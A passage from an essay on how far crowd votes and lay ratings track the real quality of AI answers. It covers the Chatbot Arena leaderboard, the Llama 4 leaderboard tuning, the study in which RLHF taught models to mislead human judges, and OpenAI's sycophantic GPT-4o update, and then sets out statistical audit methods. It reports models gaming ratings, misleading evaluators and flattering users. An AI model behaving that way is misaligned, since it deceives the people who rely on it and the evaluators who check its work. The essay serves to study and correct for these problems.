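where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If correctness has a standard deviation of 10 points across the systems on the market and appeal one of 5, the ratings correlate with correctness at 0.89, and 80% of any gain is real. Now suppose a developer has 20 versions of one model that are almost equally correct (a standard deviation of 2) but differ in appeal as much as before. The correlation falls to 0.37, and only 14% of the gain from picking the top-rated version is real. The raters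 haven't changed at all.

Training can do more damage than selection, because it can produce answers more appealing than any the experts saw when they checked the ratings.

### From votes to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in April 2023 and since renamed LMArena and then Arena, ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names.

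The organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It predicts how often one AI model will beat another using the same formula as Elo, but the scores are fitted to all the votes at once instead of being updated after each vote.

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared the votes with expert judgments. They had Berkeley graduate students rejudge 160 random battles, apparently for each of two model pairings, without knowing which model was which. The students checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per battle.

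| | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd's win rate for GPT-4 Turbo | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| Each expert's win rate for GPT-4 Turbo | 89.4%, 86.9% | 82.5%, 89.4% |
| Crowd's agreement with each expert | 72.8%, 77.8% | 73.8%, 83.1% |
| Experts' agreement with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. The crowd picked the right winner in both pairings, which is what a leaderboard needs. But its agreement with experts on single battles is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4 Turbo won so often that agreement by chance would be high. In one pairing, the crowd chose it in 81.2% of battles and one expert chose it in 89.4%. Leaving ties aside, two people choosing at random at those rates would agree 75% of the time, and the crowd and this expert agreed 72.8% of the time. In the other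 three comparisons between crowd and expert, agreement was between 5 and 12 percentage points above chance.

The researchers attributed the crowd's shortfall mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, much as crowd workers did when they were shown planted errors in Wu and Aji's experiment. The check used pairings with a clear favourite, so it provides little evidence about closely matched pairs.

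### Correcting for length and formatting

In 2024 GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, did surprisingly well on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its head-to-head comparisons and found a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks. Its rival Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused a few too many requests. A refusal can be a real fault, so voters had some good reasons for preferring GPT-4o mini as well as superficial ones.

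That August, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control. For length alone, it replaces the difference between the two models' scores in the Bradley–Terry formula with

$$\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

Here β is a model's score, L is the length of its answer, and γ, which the organisers estimate from the votes, is the advantage of being longer. Dividing by the total length makes 40 words against 20 a big difference (0.33) and 520 against 500 a small one (0.02). The full version also counts headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect.

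With the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The new ranking fits the impression many users had of these models, but it is weak evidence that the correction works, because Li and colleagues compared it with the old ranking and not with an expert audit. They also point out that their analysis is observational. An answer may be longer because it includes the reasoning, and the correction then takes away points that the model deserved.

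The organisers can only correct for features they have thought to measure. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emojis and emotional tone after noticing that newer models seemed more expressive. These adjustments cannot supply knowledge that the voters lacked. Wu and Aji's crowd often preferred false answers to correct ones even when both were the same length.

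### Private tests and the Llama 4 entry

After examining data on 2 million battles and 243 models, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025) that the leaderboard favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes Chatbot Arena for letting companies test many versions of a model in secret and publish only the best score. It counts 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release and 10 from Google between January and March. Even if all the versions are equally strong, the highest of several noisy scores will, on average, overstate their true strength.

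The two sides disagreed about the size of this effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, figures that are hard to reconcile. LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between versions. They estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

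The leaderboard's margins of error suggest that luck alone could produce the operators' figure of 11 points. In October 2026, a model with 4,892 votes had a margin of ±9 points, according to ITHome's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). If that is a 95% interval, the standard deviation at 3,000 votes would be about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 13 points too high.

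But versions of a model are seldom equally popular, and a difference in popularity doesn't shrink as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of Cohere's Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between, and a gap that wide is less likely to be luck. Two identical copies of a smaller model scored 1069 and 1052, which is within the margin of error.

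LMArena argues that it is good to help companies find their best model. This is true if voters prefer a version because it gives better answers. If the versions are about equally correct, as in the example of the 20 versions, the company is mostly choosing the most appealing one. The operators responded by marking a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in, whenever a company has tested more than ten versions at once. The new votes correct for luck in the earlier score, but not for the version's appeal to voters.

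The Llama 4 entry became the standard example. Singh and colleagues note that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use. Surge AI, a company that sells data for training AI models, says Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick specifically to do well on the leaderboard. When asked for the time, that version produced bullet points, bold text and emojis but no answer. Surge AI also reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected from coin tosses and much higher than in Chiang's check. Stronger and more similar models may be harder to judge, which could partly explain the difference, but Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are worthless.

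Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on leaderboard data. When they raised its share of a model's training data from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed requests judged by an AI model, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues rely on ArenaHard's 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard. But a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of data, which is the same problem they see in the leaderboard. The experiment shows that training on leaderboard data can raise ArenaHard scores, but only suggests that it can also win more human votes.

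### The leaderboard in 2026

Improving models with these ratings is now openly a business. LMArena (2026), which earns its money by selling evaluations to AI companies, announced $150 million in new funding in January. It said that OpenAI, Google and xAI all draw on its evaluations to improve their models for practical uses and "user preferences".

The scores at the top have become very close. In the week of 5 to 11 October, Gemini 4 Argon led the general ranking with 1525 points, and the tenth model had 1494. A model with a 31-point lead wins 54% of the time. Cohere's two versions of the same model were 38 points apart, so a company that picked the more popular of two such versions could gain more than the difference between tenth place and first.

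The operators have also begun to measure correctness separately. Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026) reports that this year Arena added a "factuality" measure for text and search, which picks out checkable claims in an answer and verifies them. This is more promising than style control because it adds information that voters don't have. How much it helps will depend on how accurate the checks are and whether companies care about the result as much as their rank.

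The voters may be changing too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* claims that people now judge AI models by higher standards. If so, Chiang's 2024 check would be out of date even if no company had tuned a model to win votes.

### Training on human approval

Developers also use ratings directly in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's ratings, train a program called a reward model to predict them, and adjust the AI model until its answers get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could still recognise wrong answers after this training.

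The study used two tasks. In the reading task, an AI model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the text. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer was written before or after the training.

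| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while the share of correct answers hardly changed, so someone who looked only at approval would have thought the models had improved. With the first kind of reading reward, people's verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance.

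Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and found serious flaws, described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training on the reading task, the AI model saw too little of each text to know the answer to about 86–88% of the questions, and the reward model saw none of the text. The AI model therefore had little chance of becoming more accurate, and the reward model could only respond to how good an argument sounded.

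Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer AI model and the full text, using the reward based on general preferences. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the texts short again, the new model learned little but, unlike the original model, did not get worse, so the change of model explains part of the difference.

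Wen's figures still show that people approved more wrong answers from those particular models, but the figures are poor evidence that ordinary training has this effect. The programming result is more reliable, because the training there cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if the flaws explained most of that result.

The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say they deliberately withheld the text from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They should have mentioned this in their paper, but many lay ratings are made under similar conditions. Gienapp's crowd workers, for example, did not check the cited documents. Training on such ratings might resemble the flawed experiment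 more than the repaired one.

The repaired experiment is also the best evidence here that preference ratings can improve correctness. The reward model was trained on people's general preferences, and once it had access to the text, training with it made answers more accurate. But people did not judge the new answers, so we can't rule out that the remaining wrong ones became more convincing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

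OpenAI has described a case in which user ratings helped make ChatGPT worse. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

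The tests before the release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The automatic tests also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and several were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the experts' unease and released the update.

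The experts had not audited errors either and had only an overall impression, but it was a better warning than the average of many users' ratings. One case can't show that experts are generally better at this, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have had doubts about versions that turned out fine. Its account also gives no figures, and because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody can tell how much of the damage the thumbs ratings caused.

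The users' preference for agreement may have been slight. Chi's lay raters found the friend's replies, which endorsed more, about as helpful as the therapist's. A slight preference is hard to detect in one set of ratings, but training can turn it into a large change in behaviour if nothing in the reward counteracts it.

Users' ratings were still informative. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users' feedback in the two days after the release helped it recognise the problem. Complaints are probably more reliable evidence about faults than approval is, since people can approve of an answer because they missed what was wrong with it.

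OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let experts' doubts block a release even when users' ratings look good. The tests will help with sycophancy, but the next training run may exaggerate some other feature that users like and nobody measures. A developer who trains on users' ratings therefore has to keep comparing those ratings with expert judgments of the newest version, because a comparison from an earlier version may no longer apply.

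## Combining many cheap ratings with a small expert audit

A developer who keeps comparing users' ratings with expert judgments has to decide how many of each to pay for. Extra ratings make the average steadier, while an audit shows how far that average is from what experts would find. Statisticians have worked out how to combine the two and how much audit work the ratings can save. The saving is usually smaller than you would expect from how closely the ratings agree with the expert judgments.

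### How many raters are enough

If single ratings have a reliability of r, the average of k ratings of the same output has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Turned round, it gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability R:

$$k = \frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}$$

In Chi's study of emotional support, agreement between single lay raters was 0.29 for soothing and 0.08 for endorsing. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 10 raters per reply for soothing and 46 for endorsing. At the 6 cents per judgment that Gienapp and colleagues paid, 46 ratings would cost $2.76 per reply, which is no longer obviously cheap.

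The formula counts everything that raters agree on as signal, including their shared mistakes. Suppose that only half of what the raters agree on is real quality, and that the other half is a shared liking for a confident tone. With a single-rater reliability of 0.29, the averages would then behave like this:

| Raters per output | Reliability of the average | Correlation with real quality, no shared bias | Correlation with real quality, half shared bias |
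|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Going from 10 raters to 100 makes the ratings almost perfectly reliable but hardly more accurate. Neither 10 raters nor 46 will notice a missing warning that none of them knows about.

### Noise on both sides

Audits are noisy too, since two teams of experts often mark different errors. Noise in either measure lowers the correlation between them:

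$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{lay}} \times R_{\text{audit}}}$$

Here r_true is the correlation the two measures would have without noise. If r_true is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.8 for the average lay rating and 0.5 for the audit, the observed correlation is only 0.57, even though lay people and experts mostly value the same things.

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation, but that estimate is only as accurate as the reliabilities. For endorsing in Chi's study, it would be 1.2, above the maximum possible correlation of 1, because the sample was too small to estimate the figures precisely. Correcting the correlation also doesn't make the ratings more useful to someone who has to work with them as they are.

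### Surrogate endpoints in drug trials

Even a high correlation across outputs doesn't show that a system with better ratings makes fewer errors. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they look for a *surrogate endpoint*, a quicker measure that can stand in for survival, because it can take years to find out whether a cancer drug prolongs life. According to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a good surrogate should predict the treatment's effect on the outcome that matters. This is a stronger requirement than correlating with that outcome among patients.

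In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition. As *Informed decision‐making* explains it, testing whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid way of testing whether they differ on the true endpoint. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, which examined whether relapses in the first year can stand in for lasting disability in multiple sclerosis, breaks the definition down into four conditions. They carry over to AI outputs if one puts systems in place of treatments:

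| In a drug trial | With AI outputs |
|---|---|
| The treatment improves the true endpoint. | One system does better than the other in the expert audit. |
| The treatment improves the surrogate. | The same system gets better lay ratings. |
| The surrogate and the true endpoint are correlated. | Outputs with higher ratings tend to have fewer errors. |
| After adjusting for the surrogate, the treatment has no further significant effect on the true endpoint. | Outputs with the same rating have equally many errors on average, whichever system produced them. |

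Item-level agreement concerns only the condition in the third row. Ratings can meet that condition and still mislead, as in this invented example. Two systems answer four questions each. One writes plainly, and the other has a polished style that earns it 15 extra points from lay raters.

| | Errors in the four answers | Lay ratings | Mean errors | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain system | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 80, 70, 60, 50 | 3 | 65 |
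| Polished system | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 90, 80, 70, 60 | 4 | 75 |

Within each system, every additional error lowers the rating by exactly 5 points, so the correlation between ratings and errors is −1. Across all eight answers it is −0.80, which most researchers would regard as excellent. But the polished system ranks first by rating even though it makes more errors. The ratings also fail the condition in the last row, because an answer rated 80 has no errors if it comes from the plain system and three if it comes from the polished one.

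That condition is very hard to meet exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* considers Prentice's criteria important as a concept but of limited practical use. The condition is also hard to check, because a small trial may have too little data to detect a remaining effect. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) suggests that the definition may have made people too pessimistic about surrogates in general.

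Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues developed a more practical approach that uses many trials. Researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the true endpoint in each trial, then measure how well the first effect predicts the second across trials. An AI developer could do the same with pairs of systems, or successive versions of one model, by comparing the difference in mean lay rating with the difference in mean audit penalty. This is similar to checking system-level agreement, but it also accounts for the size of the differences. For example, in the 2020 English–German data, the crowd ranked the systems nearly correctly but greatly understated the gaps between them.

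A measure that worked well for past systems can still fail for a new kind of change. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) describes a summarisation contest in which developers tuned their systems to ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts overlapping words. The systems' summaries eventually became indistinguishable from human ones by that metric, but people's ratings of them had hardly improved. Optimising for lay ratings would likewise be a new treatment that the past trials didn't cover.

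### Correcting the ratings with a small audit

Researchers can measure the error in lay ratings and subtract it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for doing this. The method was developed for predictions from machine-learning systems, but it makes no assumptions about where the predictions come from, so lay ratings can be used instead.

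The first step is to turn each lay rating into a predicted audit score, for example with a line fitted to an earlier audit. The estimate of a system's mean audit score is then

$$\text{estimate} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all rated}} \text{prediction}}_{\text{from the ratings}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} (\text{audit} - \text{prediction})}_{\text{correction}}$$

where N is the number of rated outputs and n the number that experts also audit. Suppose a company has lay ratings for 10,000 answers and experts audit 200 of them, picked at random. The ratings predict a mean penalty of 3.0 points. In the 200 audited answers, the real penalty is on average 1.2 points higher than predicted, so the corrected estimate is 4.2.

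In the example of the two systems, a line fitted to the plain system predicts 16 − 0.2 × rating errors per answer. The polished system has a mean rating of 75, so the line predicts an average of 1 error per answer for it. Experts who audited any of its answers would find 3 more errors than predicted, and adding these would correct the estimate to the true value of 4. If they audited only the plain system, they would find no discrepancy, and the estimate for the polished system would stay at 1.

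With a fixed prediction rule and a random audit sample, the corrected estimate matches, on average, what the experts would have found if they had audited everything, even if the ratings are badly biased. If the experts overlook a type of error, the correction will miss it too.

Good ratings make the estimate more precise. With unlimited ratings and the best weighting, the variance falls by a share of r², where r is the correlation between ratings and audit scores across outputs. Each audited output is then worth as much as

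$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

outputs in an audit without ratings. If penalties have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 200 audits alone would give a margin of error of ±0.69. Adding the 10,000 ratings narrows it to ±0.60 at r = 0.5 and to ±0.31 at r = 0.9.

| Correlation r | Audit work saved | Worth of one audited output | Highest worthwhile price of rating one output, as a share of the audit price |
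|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 1.10 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.33 | 7% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 1.96 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 5.26 | 39% |

The last column matters for lay ratings because, unlike automatic scores, they cost money. It shows how much a rating can cost before an organiser would do better to spend the whole budget on audits, assuming she would otherwise split it optimally between ratings and audits. In *Beyond Prompts*, the assessors without translation degrees cost about 13% as much per segment as the experts. At that price, their results would need to correlate with the experts' at more than 0.64 to be worth buying for this purpose.

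Hiring more raters per output raises both the correlation and the price. Noise in both the ratings and the audit keeps r² from exceeding the product of their reliabilities. If the average lay rating has a reliability of 0.8 and the audit has one of 0.5, the ratings can save at most 40% of the audit work, even if lay people and experts value exactly the same things.

### What the correction saved in practice

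Chaganty and colleagues had used essentially the same correction, called control variates, in 2018. They combined automatic metrics with human judgments of summaries and of answers to questions, which reduced the number of human judgments needed by 7% to 13%. One metric ranked question-answering systems much as people did, but its correlation with human judgments of one system's individual answers was only 0.31. The judges were Mechanical Turk workers, so even the more expensive ratings in this comparison came from a crowd.

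The study also shows that improving the human task can make the cheap scores more useful. When workers gave summaries an overall score from 1 to 3, the noise in their scores was as large as the real variation in quality. With that much noise, even a perfect metric could only double the value of each judgment. When workers instead edited each summary to improve it, the noise fell to about a third of the real variation. For one system, the saving from the metric rose from about 6% to 13%. Editing cost 40 cents per summary instead of 15, so it doesn't necessarily lower the total cost.

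The metrics are much better than they were in 2018, but they still save only a modest amount of human annotation. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) applied the correction to six sets of WMT data. Three of the sets used professional MQM audits, so the results on those sets show how much expert work the metrics could save.

| WMT 2022, MQM audits | Audit work saved by the best metric | That metric's correlation with the audit across systems | Variance if the two systems translate different texts (same texts = 1) |
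|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 15.5% | 0.94 | 2.28 |
| English–Russian | 13.5% | 0.95 | 2.81 |
| Chinese–English | 9.3% | 0.94 | 2.28 |

A metric with a system-level correlation of about 0.95 still saved less than a sixth of the audit work. Gao and colleagues were comparing pairs of systems, so the r in the formula is the correlation between the metric's and the auditors' score differences for two translations of the same text. Metrics generally predicted these differences less well than they predicted the scores of single translations. When both translations are good, the metric has to detect a small difference, and much of what the auditors report may be noise.

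The last column shows a much larger saving that requires no lay ratings. Having the experts audit both systems on the same texts more than halved the variance in all three sets, because comparing systems on different texts adds the differences between the texts to the noise. An organiser who is short of money should have both systems audited on the same texts before buying any lay ratings.

The correction was most valuable for guarding against false certainty. Gao and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals using only scores from GEMBA, a metric based on a language model. The intervals were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference between the systems. After the correction, close to 95% did, and the intervals were still narrower than those based on human judgments alone.

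Very small audits can still make results look more certain than they are. In simulations with 20 audited outputs, the standard test for a difference between two systems wrongly found one in up to 12% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which estimates how large a gap chance can produce by randomly reversing the signs of the differences, stayed close to 5%. Researchers can calculate the sample size they need beforehand with the free software that accompanies *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

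Results for AI judges are consistent with these. Gao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt subtitled "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data", which would mean a saving of at most half.

All these figures are for automatic scores. We can roughly estimate the saving from lay ratings using Chi's study, by treating the agreement between the lay and expert averages as a correlation. Lay ratings would then save 28% of the expert work for soothing, 26% for reframing and 17% for endorsing, not counting the lay raters' pay. These savings would be larger than those from the translation metrics, but they apply to estimating how often one system does something. The saving would probably be smaller for comparing two systems.

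### A test for replacing raters

Unlike prediction-powered inference, which keeps the experts involved, the alternative annotator test assesses whether they can be replaced. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) designed it for AI models in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, but it could also be applied to a lay rater or the average of ten lay ratings.

At least three experts and the candidate judge the same 50 to 100 outputs. The researcher then leaves out one expert and checks, for each output, whether the candidate or that expert comes closer to the remaining experts' judgments. A tie counts for both. The candidate beats the expert if

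$$\text{candidate's share} > \text{expert's share} - \varepsilon$$

by a statistically significant margin. Each share is the proportion of outputs on which that rater came at least as close as the other, and ε is an allowance for the candidate's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the comparison is with experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The researcher repeats this for every expert, corrects for the number of tests, and accepts the candidate if it beats at least half of them.

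The test has two advantages over a correlation. It compares the candidate with what an expert achieves, so it doesn't require more agreement than experts have with one another. It also gives a clear yes or no. Calderon and colleagues tried it with six AI models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one version of the instructions.

Whether an AI judge passed depended heavily on the question it had to answer. In one dataset, experts assessed the emotional support that AI models gave to queer teenagers. All the AI judges passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine aspects. Calderon and colleagues therefore advise testing each aspect and each subject area separately. Separate tests would be just as necessary for lay raters.

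The test is weakest when errors are rare. In a dataset of news summaries, experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed the test for consistency because it also gave mostly top scores, even though its ratings across all aspects had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' ratings.

The same could happen with lay raters. Suppose 5 of 100 medical answers contain a dangerous error, three experts catch all five, and a lay crowd approves every answer. When one expert is left out, the crowd agrees with the other two as well as the left-out expert does on 95 answers, while the left-out expert does at least as well as the crowd on all 100. The gap of 5 percentage points is significantly smaller than even the strictest recommended allowance, so the crowd would pass the test with a sensitivity of zero. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare verdicts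 more weight to reduce this problem. For dangerous errors, measuring sensitivity directly would be simpler.

The test also does not check for biases between systems. If lay raters favour one system's style, this may cause too few disagreements, or disagreements too small, for them to fail the test, and the ranking can still be wrong.

In practice, crowd workers and experts rarely all judge the same outputs. *AltRA-Test* (2026) does not require them to. It repeatedly draws several human judgments for each output, replaces one with the AI model's, and checks whether the group still agrees about as well. About 100 outputs were often enough, and AI models passed in about half of the cases. Lay raters could take the AI model's place here too, though agreement within a group is no better at revealing errors that are rare or that everyone misses.

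The alternative annotator test is therefore useful for checking whether lay raters can take over a routine judgment, such as whether a reply acknowledges someone's feelings. It is a poor basis for certifying medical advice or ranking AI systems of similar quality.

### A procedure for checking lay ratings

An organiser who wants to use lay ratings can combine these methods as follows.

1. Decide whether the ratings are meant to choose between systems or to approve one for patients. Approval also requires a limit on dangerous errors.

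2. Set a tolerance before seeing any results, for example that the ratings may misjudge the difference between two systems by at most half a penalty point. The whole confidence interval for the bias has to lie within the tolerance. Otherwise a small, noisy audit could pass just because it found nothing significant.

3. Have experts audit a random sample from every system, on the same inputs and without knowing which system produced which output. It is tempting to audit only outputs with low ratings, but then the experts would never see the errors that lay raters missed. A second expert should repeat part of the audit to show how noisy it is. With a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of 0.5, measuring one system's mean penalty to within half a point takes about 290 audited outputs.

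4. Calculate the average difference between audit and prediction for each system, and compare these averages. Only a difference between them can change the ranking.

5. Check separately how much each type of error lowers the ratings. If answers with missing warnings get the same ratings as complete ones, the organiser has found a blind spot and needs experts or a specific question to cover it. When a type of error is too rare to turn up in the sample, she can plant some. Finding no dangerous error in 300 random leaflets still leaves room for a true rate of about 1%, and ratings from people who can't see such errors won't narrow that down.

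6. If the bias is within the tolerance, use the ratings for the decision they were tested on. If it isn't, use the corrected estimate instead, or audit more outputs.

7. Audit a new sample after every change to the model, its instructions or the layout of its answers.
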